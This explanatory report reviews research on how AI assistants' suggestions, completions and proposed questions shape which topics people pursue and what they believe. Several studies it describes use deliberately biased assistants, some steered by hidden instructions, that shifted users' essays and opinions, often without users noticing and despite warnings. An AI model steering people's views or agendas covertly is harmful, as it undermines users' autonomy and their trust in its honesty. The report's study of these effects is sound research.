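# How AI assistants shape which questions and problems people choose to pursue

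## How an assistant can influence what people work on

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Most run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. People use assistants to write, search, plan and do research, and an assistant often offers something nobody specifically requested, such as the end of a sentence, a further question or a whole project. In this report, a suggestion is any unrequested text, idea, question or goal of this kind, which the person may take or leave. Researchers in several fields, from human-computer interaction to the philosophy of science, now study how far suggestions change what people attend to and what they decide to do. A small influence on which problem someone chooses can matter more than a large gain in speed, because the choice determines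 what the later work is for.

A hypothetical first-year doctoral student in geography has a vague interest in how cities cope with extreme heat. She describes it to an assistant in two sentences and asks for help finding a topic. The assistant treats heat as a matter of trees and paved surfaces, lists eight possible projects, and offers to look up free satellite data. She had started to think about elderly tenants who cannot afford to cool a bedroom at night, but none of the projects concerns tenants, and she forgets the idea. Over the next hour she reads, and comes to believe, that tree cover explains much of the difference in temperature between neighbourhoods. That afternoon the assistant writes working code for the satellite images. By Friday she has settled on what may be a very good project, mapping how shade in one city has changed over twenty years.

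The assistant could have influenced her at four points:

- Which questions came to mind. A change in the topics or problems a person attends to is an agenda effect.
- How she described the problem. If heat is a matter of land cover, a planting plan would solve it. If it is a matter of housing, the solution might be a rule about what landlords must provide. A change of this sort is a framing effect.
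- What she believed about it, here that trees matter most. A change in a person's view, which researchers measure after the interaction, is an opinion shift.
- What she decided to spend the next three years on. That decision is pursuit.

An assistant can influence one part of a person's research without influencing the others. A researcher might reject its claim about trees and still spend three years studying trees to refute it.

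### Generation, pursuit and acceptance

Philosophers of science already have terms for much of this. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) divides scientific work into generation (how scientists produce ideas), pursuit (how they decide which ideas to work on) and acceptance (how ideas become established knowledge). Agenda and framing effects belong mainly to generation. Opinion shifts belong only loosely to acceptance, because one student's belief is not established knowledge. Ting and colleagues think AI's effect on pursuit may be its "most profound and least examined".

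In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) explains the problem he was addressing. A new theory usually has less evidence in its favour than the established one. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no rival would get the attention it needs to catch up, yet scientists do replace theories. Laudan's answer was that different standards apply to the two decisions. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it only means working on it, and a scientist can have good reason to work on a theory that the evidence does not yet favour. When John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, the established account of chemical reactions had a century of support and Dalton's had serious problems. But the atomic theory predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists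 a great deal to measure. Conversely, an accepted result can leave little to pursue. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, closed the research programme by solving a long-standing problem.

*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) takes its description of pursuing an idea from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Someone who pursues an idea words it more precisely, works out how it bears on rival or related ideas, applies it to new subjects, and tests its consequences. The description does not include believing the idea. Duerr and Fischer treat the decision to pursue an idea as something like an investment, in which the researcher weighs the value and likelihood of the possible results against what the work will require. They doubt that this weighing usually reduces to a calculation, but if two projects have the same expected gain, the one that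 takes less effort is the better choice.

This makes influence harder to measure. The student may still believe, and say on any questionnaire, that the tenants' question is more important, yet spend the next three years on the satellites because the code the assistant wrote for her that afternoon tipped her towards them.

Fischer also distinguishes what is worth pursuing for a research community from what is worth pursuing for an individual with particular training and equipment. With an assistant's help, a thousand students could each choose a project that is sensible for them, such as mapping shade, and their field could end up with a thousand versions of the same project.

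### Agendas and omissions

Media researchers were studying a version of the first question, what comes to mind, long before language models existed. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen remarked that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw turned the remark into a research programme in 1972, when they compared the issues that news media stressed during an election campaign with the issues that uncommitted voters in one community thought most important. The two sets of priorities matched, and they called this agenda-setting. Audiences infer an issue's importance from cues, which McCombs says in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* include the lead story on page one, large headlines and the opening item of a newscast. The nearest equivalents in an assistant's answer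 are probably the order of a list and the number of words each item gets.

A match between news coverage and readers' priorities does not show which caused the other, since editors may print what readers already care about. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, used experiments to address this problem. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to Yale on several consecutive days to watch what they believed was the previous evening's news. The researchers had cut some stories from the recordings and spliced in others. Over four days, one group of 13 people saw eighteen minutes of reports on weaknesses in American defence, and another group of 15 saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of eight national problems, while its position stayed stable in the other group.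 In a second experiment, with 44 people, pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw stories about it. Stories about inflation had no such effect, probably because participants had already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20.

The experiments show that coverage can cause concern, but the groups were tiny. The final questionnaire also came only a day after the last broadcast, so the experiments cannot show how long the effect lasts. The failure with inflation suggests that agenda effects can be largest when a person's priorities are still unsettled, as they are for a new doctoral student consulting an AI assistant.

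Later work extended the idea from topics to how topics are described. Kiousis and McCombs (2004) distinguish the prominence of an issue from the prominence of its attributes. They cite a revision of Cohen's remark, according to which the media may also tell people how to think about an issue, "and even what to do about it". This effect is close to framing.

A newspaper's editors choose the subject and show every reader the same front page, while an assistant usually answers one person in private, after that person has spoken. The student's own two sentences, for example, helped set the direction of the conversation. So the media experiments make agenda effects from assistants plausible, but they don't show how large those effects are.

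An answer's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* recounts how Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this point about city politics in 1962, in a dispute with the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl had studied influence in New Haven by looking at decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and had judged most influential the people whose proposals succeeded. Bachrach and Baratz replied that power has two faces. People exercise it when they win a decision and when they keep an issue from coming up for decision, and a study of decisions alone will miss the second. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third face, shaping what people want in the first place.

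The tenants in the student's story are an issue of this kind. Nobody argued against writing about them, and she never decided to leave them out. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Reactive Writers*, based on interviews with 19 people who had just written short opinion pieces with an AI system that completed their sentences. The writers felt in control because they could refuse or edit any completion, but they "could not choose which AI ideas they saw".

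It is less clear whether "power" is the right word. Dahl defined it in 1957 as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Baldwin reads "get" as implying a purpose, while Lukes thinks the definition is broad enough to include accidental effects. An assistant's list may omit tenants without anyone intending it. "Influence" is the safer term because it covers unintended effects as well as planned ones, though the lesson about omissions holds under either term.

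### The channels

An assistant can reach a person's choice of work by at least seven routes, and a single afternoon may involve several of them.

- Inline suggestions are completions that appear at the cursor while someone is writing. In the system that Bhat and colleagues used, they typically came up after a two-second pause in typing, when the writer's next thought may still be half formed. Bhat and colleagues give the name reactive writing to composition that starts from judging such text instead of from one's own ideas.
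- Chat answers contain a selection of facts and a vocabulary for discussing them. The student's heat problem became a land-cover problem here.
- Proposed next questions appear at the end of an answer, often as buttons. Clicking on one takes less effort than thinking of another.
- Lists of ideas set options side by side, in some order, and leave the rest out.
- Drafted goals are plans, research aims or to-do lists that the assistant words on the person's behalf. The student might receive a paragraph that begins "My project aims to" and find that she only wants to change the adjectives.
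- Agents that act unasked are assistants that take steps on their own initiative. One might scan new papers overnight and start an analysis, so that by morning one of several possible projects is already under way.
- Cheaper work need not involve a suggestion at all. When an assistant cuts the labour in some projects and not in others, it changes their relative cost. Ting and colleagues worry that researchers' standards for what is worth doing could drift towards whatever AI makes easy, without anyone having decided that they should.

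### Influence as a difference

If the assistant influenced the student, she would have done something different without it. What she would have done is the counterfactual baseline, the "otherwise" in Dahl's definition. Nobody can observe it in a single case, because she cannot live the same week both with and without the assistant. Her own account is weak evidence. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed denied any influence because they had chosen not to use some of the suggestions, but that does not show what they would have written alone.

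The baseline also depends on whether the student would otherwise have had no help, a search engine, or an hour with her supervisor. The assistant's influence could look strong compared with one of these alternatives and negligible compared with another.

A difference from the baseline is not in itself a harm. Supervisors, colleagues and books all change what people work on, and a student whom nobody influenced would be in a poor position to choose. Lukes originally held that power always works against the interests of the person under it, but Baldwin reports that Lukes withdrew this claim in 2005, with teaching and parenting among his counterexamples. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes the same allowance for chatbots, since a user may change their mind because the chatbot explained the details of a complex policy. To tell good influence from bad, it compares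 the shifts that follow a chat with those that follow a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts. There is no obvious equivalent for the choice of a research problem. One concern there is whether the goal is still the student's own, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

Researchers estimate the baseline with a control group of people who do the same task without the assistant or with a neutral substitute. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence of the assistant's effect. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, including 462 in which people wrote without AI. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to chatbots and gave each a one-in-four chance of a conversation about travel instead of policy. They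 included the travel conversations because half of their policy topics concerned chatbots, and merely talking to one might have changed people's views.

After the policy conversations, participants' opinions were slightly more spread out than before, and the increase was statistically significant. But the difference from the travel group, which served as the control, was not significant (p = 0.07, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time). A before-and-after comparison alone would have suggested that the policy conversations had an effect, which the comparison with the control group does not firmly support.

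Studies in this area often report the size of an effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of something happening in two groups. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 of 100 unaided writers mention a topic, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 50 of 100 assisted writers mention it, their odds are 1, and the odds ratio is 4. The share of writers who mention the topic is only 2.5 times as large, so an odds ratio can make an effect seem bigger than the percentages do.

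Cohen's d is used for quantities that vary by degree, such as ratings. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 69 percent of the other group. Cohen's d does not measure how many people changed, because the same value can result from everyone changing a little or a few people changing a lot.

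## Topics and questions: what people write and ask about after seeing suggestions

Inline suggestions are the easiest kind to study, because software can record every completion a writer sees and every word they type. Bhat and colleagues combined such records with interviews to study how completions change both the writing process and the finished text. Their participants wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, in an editor that looked like a Reddit discussion page. When they paused, a language model based on GPT-3 suggested a continuation. The researchers had instructed the model to write either positively or critically about social media, to make its influence easier to see.

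### How writers handled the suggestions

Immediately after finishing, 19 writers each watched a replay of their session. An interviewer stopped it at important moments and asked what they had been thinking. Bhat and colleagues used these accounts to describe reactive writing as a sequence of three steps.

Suggestions can change what people write about, first by capturing their attention. Writers usually started from something of their own, such as friends they had made during the pandemic, but stopped to read when a completion appeared. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one trained writer said. "I'm reading the sentence." Judging a sentence also took less effort than composing one. Partly for this reason, Bhat and colleagues advise designers not to place suggestions that might change the topic near the cursor.

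Next the writer decides whether to keep the suggested text, a step the researchers call agreement-governed inclusion. Most writers considered only whether they agreed with a sentence, not whether it made the point they most wanted to make, and some accepted anything that did not contradict their argument. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Two others came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted sentences before reading to the end. Default effects and automation bias may both make writers more willing to accept suggestions.

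In the last step, post-hoc personalization, writers shortened the text, swapped words and added examples from their lives, but they usually kept the idea. One writer was unsure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, but deleted only "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society".

A suggestion could set the topic even when the writer rejected it. Two people who disagreed with the positive assistant argued against it, so they wrote about subjects it had raised. This influence would not show up in a count of accepted words.

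One writer noticed that their post had moved away from their original neutral position but still felt in control. They were "fine with it" because they could always take the text back. That confidence is reasonable for any single sentence, though not for the choice of topics. Three of the 19 writers, however, found the assistant constantly intrusive, and the trained writer typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing.

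### Topics in the essays

Interviews with 19 people can suggest how the influence works but not how common it is. To estimate that, the researchers used the 1,291 logged sessions from an opinion experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). Of these writers, 423 had the positive assistant, 406 had the critical one and the rest had none.

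People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues simulated how long suggestions would have been visible during the pauses of people who wrote alone, and got 72 seconds. People with an assistant probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions, which fits what the interviewees said about their attention.

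The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into twenty topics, such as "Addiction and distraction" or "Global connectivity & networks". Addiction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's essays. Across all twenty topics and both assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the essays (R² = 0.85), and each additional percentage point in the suggestions went with 0.64 of a point in the essays. For text that people typed themselves, the suggestions accounted for 51% of the variation, and each additional point went with 0.24 of a point.

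The 0.85 describes 40 group averages, one for each topic under each assistant. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the figure does not mean that suggestions determine 85% of what a particular person writes about.

Bhat and colleagues also found that individual writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of mentioning it anywhere in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. If 20% of people would raise a topic without seeing a suggestion, those odds ratios would mean that about 50% of people who saw one would mention the topic, and about 29% would write about it in their own words. Much of the association, though not all, therefore seems to come from text that people accepted from the assistant.

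### Which way the influence runs

These odds ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continued what the writer had already typed. Someone who begins a sentence about teenagers and their phones is likely to get a suggestion about addiction, and might have written about addiction anyway. Essay length could also inflate the ratios, since longer essays have room for more topics and usually contain more pauses at which suggestions can appear. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

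The comparison between the two assistants is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone, while people with the positive assistant devoted more to global connectivity and to friends and family. The writers' prior interests are very unlikely to explain this difference, since the groups were large and random.

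Some of the agenda effect could be a by-product of a shift in opinion. The researchers had given the assistants opposite opinions, and the suggested topics differed along with those opinions. Someone the assistant had made more critical would naturally write more about harms.

An earlier experiment largely avoids this problem. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to possible guests on a hospitality website. The researchers had trained three versions of GPT-2, an older language model, on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles so that each favoured a different topic, and they assigned the versions to participants at random. The table gives the average number of words that the 192 people in the analysis wrote on each topic.

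| The assistant favoured | Words on interests | Words on work | Words on hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and hobbies | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work and education | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality and guests | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People wrote more than twice as much about their work when the assistant favoured work. The effect on hospitality was weaker, probably because people writing to future guests write about hospitality anyway, much as the New Haven viewers already cared about inflation.

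Poddar and colleagues also tried to separate the assistants' indirect influence from the text that writers accepted. In their statistical model, people with the interests assistant wrote about ten more words on their interests than people with the work assistant, even if they accepted none of its text. This estimate is less reliable than the figures in the table because each writer chose how much text to accept. Another weakness is that the two people who labelled the topics knew which assistant each participant had used. The study also had no group that wrote without an assistant, so it cannot show what anyone would have written alone.

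Together, the two studies make it very likely that a biased assistant changes what people write about. It is much less certain how much an ordinary assistant does, because both experiments used old models and deliberate biases, and Bhat and colleagues limit their strongest conclusions to opinionated systems. A newer model might have more influence because its sentences are more persuasive, or less because it is better at continuing the thought the writer already had. Even a model with no intended bias could influence what people write about, since it has to suggest one topic and not another.

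*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports a 2026 experiment in which people's answers resembled the AI's suggestion more closely when it was a complete answer than when it was an outline. The resemblance was clear in wording, structure and sentiment, but less consistent in overall meaning. Suggestions may sometimes broaden the range of topics people write about rather than narrow it. In an earlier creative-writing study reviewed in *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), writers thought that GPT-2's output had done this for them. That was their own impression, but it is plausible for someone who has run out of ideas.

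### Suggested next questions

A suggested question can have a larger effect than a suggested sentence, because it influences what the person reads next. Google introduced search suggestions as an option in 2004 and made them standard in 2008, according to *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017). In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) concluded from a series of randomised experiments that a search engine could use suggestions to manipulate what people search for.

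Search engines complete a query that the user has begun, whereas chat assistants can propose a new one. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), on suggestions for online shopping, includes instructions for a model to write three options for the user to click. The options should narrow a clear but broad intention by asking about details or next steps, and broaden a specific one with alternatives or related questions. The model must also write them "from the user's perspective", so each option reads like something the user might have typed.

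Companies rely heavily on clicks to decide which questions to suggest. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), researchers working on Baidu's assistant trained a system on two weeks of click records. In a week-long trial on an assistant called Cici, the best method in *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) raised the click-through rate, the number of clicks per display, by 34% over the baseline. Its developers also had people check whether the suggestions were useful. *What to Edit Next* (2026) reports a two-week trial in the Qwen app, with millions of users in each group. The main measures were clicks on suggested image edits, how often people took an image away and how long conversations lasted.

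These trials are randomised and very large, and they show that better-tuned suggestions attract more clicks, but not what people would have asked without suggestions. In the Qwen trial, for instance, the control group also saw suggestions, which came from a simpler system.

A click may also matter less than the way people word their own questions. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, assigned 80 people at random to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search, with Google's AI summaries turned off. Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished. In their diaries, they rarely mentioned following a question or link that the tool had suggested (4% of entries with ChatGPT and 5% with Google). But they started differently:

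- A narrow first query appeared in 33% of the ChatGPT entries and 4% of the Google entries. One ChatGPT user gave a rough height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient to eat, while a Google user searched for the amounts in a balanced meal.
- Casual browsing, with no particular question in mind, appeared in 9% of the ChatGPT entries and 44% of the Google entries.

Mittal and colleagues warn against treating these counts as precise measurements, and so many people dropped out that the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Diaries also capture only what people notice. One participant asked ChatGPT about nutrients for a balanced meal, received a meal plan, and ended up with a grocery list after ChatGPT offered one. A person could easily accept several such offers without thinking of them as suggestions.

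The conversational format may explain part of the difference in first queries. In *Starting Conversations with Search Engines* (2023), a study of product search, people gave a chatbot longer queries with more key facts than they typed into a search bar, especially after the chatbot asked a generic follow-up question. More detail helps an assistant answer precisely, but it also narrows the range of topics the answer might cover.

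Assistants may have less influence over the topic a person starts with. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) examined two months of browsing records and found that people tended to use a search engine first and an assistant later. Someone who has already searched probably has at least a rough topic by the time they open a chat. But the records contain only times and website addresses, so they cannot show whether the assistant then changed the question.

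### Assistants that speak first

Some assistants now propose a topic before the user types anything. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance uses in a chat product with hundreds of millions of users. About 20% of the people who open the product leave without starting a conversation. To reduce that number, the system uses summaries of a user's past conversations to identify the interests they seem most likely to return to, then generates a short list of opening questions. Its training rewards varied lists of questions that people are likely to click and that lead to more conversation.

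In one example of this selection, a user's history included planning a weekend, translating a Latin article on philosophy, following AI trends and several conversations about anime and costumes. The system kept anime, costumes and AI but dropped philosophy. Its opening questions covered anime conventions, a beginner's costume, films for the weekend and a technical point about language models. Zheng and colleagues describe such omissions as filtering out noise, and the translation may well have been a chore. But the same filtering could remove a person's most serious project if that project rarely produces clicks. Overall, the opening questions leaned further towards psychology, entertainment, and anime and games than the selected interests did, although they covered a broader range of topics than the questions they replaced.

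In a live trial lasting more than a month, the new questions raised the click-through rate by about 9.4%, but the share of users who started a conversation rose by only about 0.13%. (The paper's abstract gives the increase in clicks as 94%, while its results table uses parts per thousand.) Many of the extra clicks may have replaced something the user would have typed. In that case, the system mainly changed what people talked about and had little effect on whether they started a conversation. Alternatively, clicks may account for so few conversations that even a 9.4% increase makes little difference to the total. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

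Click data also can't show whether users would have preferred a question they never saw. *InitGen* (2026) covers a similar system in OPPO's phone assistant, which has more than 150 million monthly users, and notes that click data exist only for questions the assistant displayed.

An assistant that speaks first can also widen what people look at. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) studied people who were bored with a social media feed but could not say what they wanted instead. After someone has scrolled through about 20 posts, their assistant, RED-REC, describes the feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and offers three or four directions to click on. It asks at most one further question, then gradually mixes new material into the feed.

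The experiment compared 14 people who used RED-REC with 14 who had a chat panel that only asked "How can I help you?" and waited. Everyone began with a feed in which two subjects made up about 80% of the posts. Over 15 minutes, the RED-REC group looked at an average of 7.4 of the 14 available categories, and the other group looked at 4.1. Half of the second group did not open the chat panel in the first five minutes, in several cases because they did not know what to say. Some of the difference was almost guaranteed, because RED-REC replaced a fifth to a third of the posts each time the feed refreshed. The comparison is still good evidence that an assistant can broaden the range of topics people look at under these conditions.

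People in the RED-REC group rated how in control they felt at 5.14 out of 7, compared with 4.89 in the other group, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.51). The sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of felt control. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about half a point lower to one point higher. The study also lasted a single session and used a fixed collection of 320 posts, far fewer than a real feed contains. Feeling in control is also a limited test, since most of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control too.

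Xie and Qi attribute their result to the user becoming an "editor" instead of an "author", since reacting to an option is easier than producing a request. This is very close to reactive writing, yet one study treats the change mainly as a help and the other mainly as a risk. This may be because the suggestions replaced different things. The writers had often begun to form an idea when a completion interrupted them. The people with the repetitive feed mostly had no alternative in mind, and many would have kept scrolling without the assistant. An assistant usually cannot tell which situation a silent user is in.

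An assistant can also lead the conversation by asking for information. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with two assistants, in random order. One was an ordinary version of Google's Gemini, and the other was the Wayfinding AI, which the researchers had trained to find out more about the person's situation. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini.

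People using the Wayfinding AI spent more of their turns answering its questions, so the assistant set more of the direction. With the ordinary assistant, people more often asked it to expand on a point or moved to a new subject. One went from a question about a vaccine to asking whether type 2 diabetes can be reversed. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary assistant, while conversations about other health matters did not differ significantly in length. People rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful and relevant but had no clear preference about which assistant to use in future. Its questions may be what someone needs when they want to know why they have a rash, but they might be less welcome to someone who is still deciding what to ask.

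The Wayfinding AI also had a different layout, with questions in one column and answers in another, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the layout. An earlier round of the research suggests that the layout mattered. In that round, the assistant put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one person in ten answered any of them directly. Another participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

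## Opinions: when suggestions change what people think

An assistant can also change what a writer thinks about the subject. Early evidence came from the experiment in which suggestions changed the topics people covered in essays on social media. Jakesch and colleagues ran it with 1,506 people in the United States, of whom 507 wrote alone, 508 had the positive assistant and 491 had the critical one. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether, overall, social media is good for society.

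The assistants had a large effect on the essays. According to a separate group of 500 people who labelled the sentences, people who wrote alone argued for social media in 28% of their sentences and against it in 38%. The positive assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would be favourable, which would raise 28% to about 44%, and the critical assistant roughly doubled the odds of an unfavourable one. Haste explains some of this, since people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely. But even those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time for the required five sentences, wrote essays that leaned toward the assistant's view.

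The assistants affected people's essays more than twice as much as the opinions people reported in a survey soon afterwards. In the survey, 35% of those who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. The effect on survey answers (Cohen's d) was 0.22 for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, compared with about 0.5 for the essays.

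Few people noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with their assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view earlier might have committed people to it. These recalled opinions differed slightly depending on which assistant the person had used. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is still sound, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

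### A second pair of experiments

Several of the same researchers later measured opinions in advance. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people and registered their plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

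In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote alone. A second group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which had instructions to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then rated their opinion of testing on a five-point scale, with questions on unrelated topics mixed in to disguise the study's purpose.

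People who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. They also moved further than those who only read the list. Roughly 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too.

The second experiment involved 1,097 people, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant ran on GPT-4, and its slant was liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a constitutional argument for making the death penalty illegal. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier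 opinions towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

About three-quarters of participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. They told some participants about the bias before writing and others right after, but neither message, Dolan reports, reduced the shift in opinion.

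The later warning's failure is more surprising than the earlier one's, since by then people knew that someone had slanted the suggestions and could have corrected for it. But a general warning does not identify the arguments the assistant left out, so to correct their opinion, writers would have to work out what they would have written alone. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning next to each biased suggestion would work better.

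### Self-persuasion

Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the shift to the writers' own essays. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and with an AI assistant it would work roughly as follows:

1. A one-sided argument appears while the person is composing a sentence.
2. The person accepts it, adapts it or writes something similar, so the essay becomes more one-sided than it would otherwise have been.
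3. When someone later asks for their opinion, they report a view closer to what they have just written.

There are several explanations for the last step. In Dolan's article, Williams-Ceci gives three:

- Cognitive dissonance. Having written something they do not believe makes people uncomfortable, so they adjust their stated opinion to match it.
- Self-perception. People infer what they think partly from what they have said and done. This should matter most for those who had no firm opinion to begin with.
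- Biased scanning. After someone has spent several minutes on arguments for one side, those arguments come to mind more easily.

Under all three explanations, writers do much of the work of persuading themselves, so they may feel little outside pressure to resist, which could help explain why the warnings failed.

The comparison with the list is the best evidence for self-persuasion. Both groups saw the AI's arguments and wrote an essay, so reading the arguments cannot explain the whole effect. But unlike a list, autocomplete presents arguments one at a time, fits them to the sentence in progress and offers more whenever the writer pauses, so people may just have paid more attention to them.

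The results for people who accepted no suggestions are harder to explain. If writing the essay is what persuades people, those who kept the AI's words out of theirs should have been influenced less. They may still have put the AI's arguments in their own words, as some writers in the earlier interviews did, or reading the suggestions may have been enough to influence them. Because these people chose to reject the suggestions, they are not a random sample, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is less reliable than comparing the full groups.

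A cleaner test might show two groups the same suggestions at the same moments and let only one group insert the text. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a specific mechanism.

Jakesch and colleagues considered two other explanations: that the assistant supplied convincing new information, and that people deferred to it as they might to another person. If new information were the main cause, the essays should have become more slanted as the writer read more suggestions, but they were slanted from the first sentence. Most participants considered the assistant knowledgeable, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to follow it. Neither observation is decisive, and more than one process could be involved.

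### Assistants without instructions to take sides

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built the assistants to be biased. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong bias to find out what was possible. In their sample of suggestions, 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side. In early tests, the model tended to follow the writer's opinion whenever the writer argued strongly for the other side. The researchers prevented this by inserting a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete system has no such instruction, so it might reinforce a writer's opinion more often than change it.

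An earlier experiment found no transfer of bias from an AI assistant to its users. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a paper on gender bias in student writing, gives the assistant's own lack of bias as the likely reason.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, tested the objection directly, with chat instead of autocomplete. They had 1,523 Americans consider one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. The researchers had already measured where dozens of models stood on these topics, and for the experiment they chose models that leaned clearly one way. For each topic, a participant had one of the following at random:

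- a three-minute chat with a conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning model that had hidden instructions to argue that side of the proposal
- a three-minute chat with a model from the same set that had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally
- a three-minute chat with a separate model that had instructions to present both sides
- no chat at all.

The participant then chose to support or oppose the proposal. The steered and unsteered chats used the same models and differed only in their hidden instructions.

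Across steered and unsteered chats combined, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to side with the model. The estimated effect in unsteered chats was −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and instructions to argue a side added about 10.6 points. The combined figure therefore doesn't measure how ordinary use affects people's opinions. An earlier version of the paper reported shifts of up to 5 points in conversations where people were only seeking information, but the newer experiment found no such effect.

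The result for unsteered chats does not rule out a small influence. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.17. If 50% of people whose model leaned one way supported a proposal, an odds ratio of 1.17 would mean about 54% support among people whose model leaned the other way. The researchers had set out to detect a much larger gap, equivalent to about 61% against 50%.

It is also unclear how much opinion the unsteered models expressed. Only 50% of their conversations ended on the side the researchers had predicted from the model's survey answers, compared with 60% of the steered ones. In a separate test, Aldahoul and colleagues had five recent models respond to political requests people had made in real conversations. Three language models acted as judges and classified between 64% and 80% of each model's replies as neutral. A model may pick a side when a researcher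 makes it answer "support" or "oppose", yet say little in favour of that side when a user asks for information. If so, the chats had no effect because they contained little slant, and a more slanted unsteered model might still influence people.

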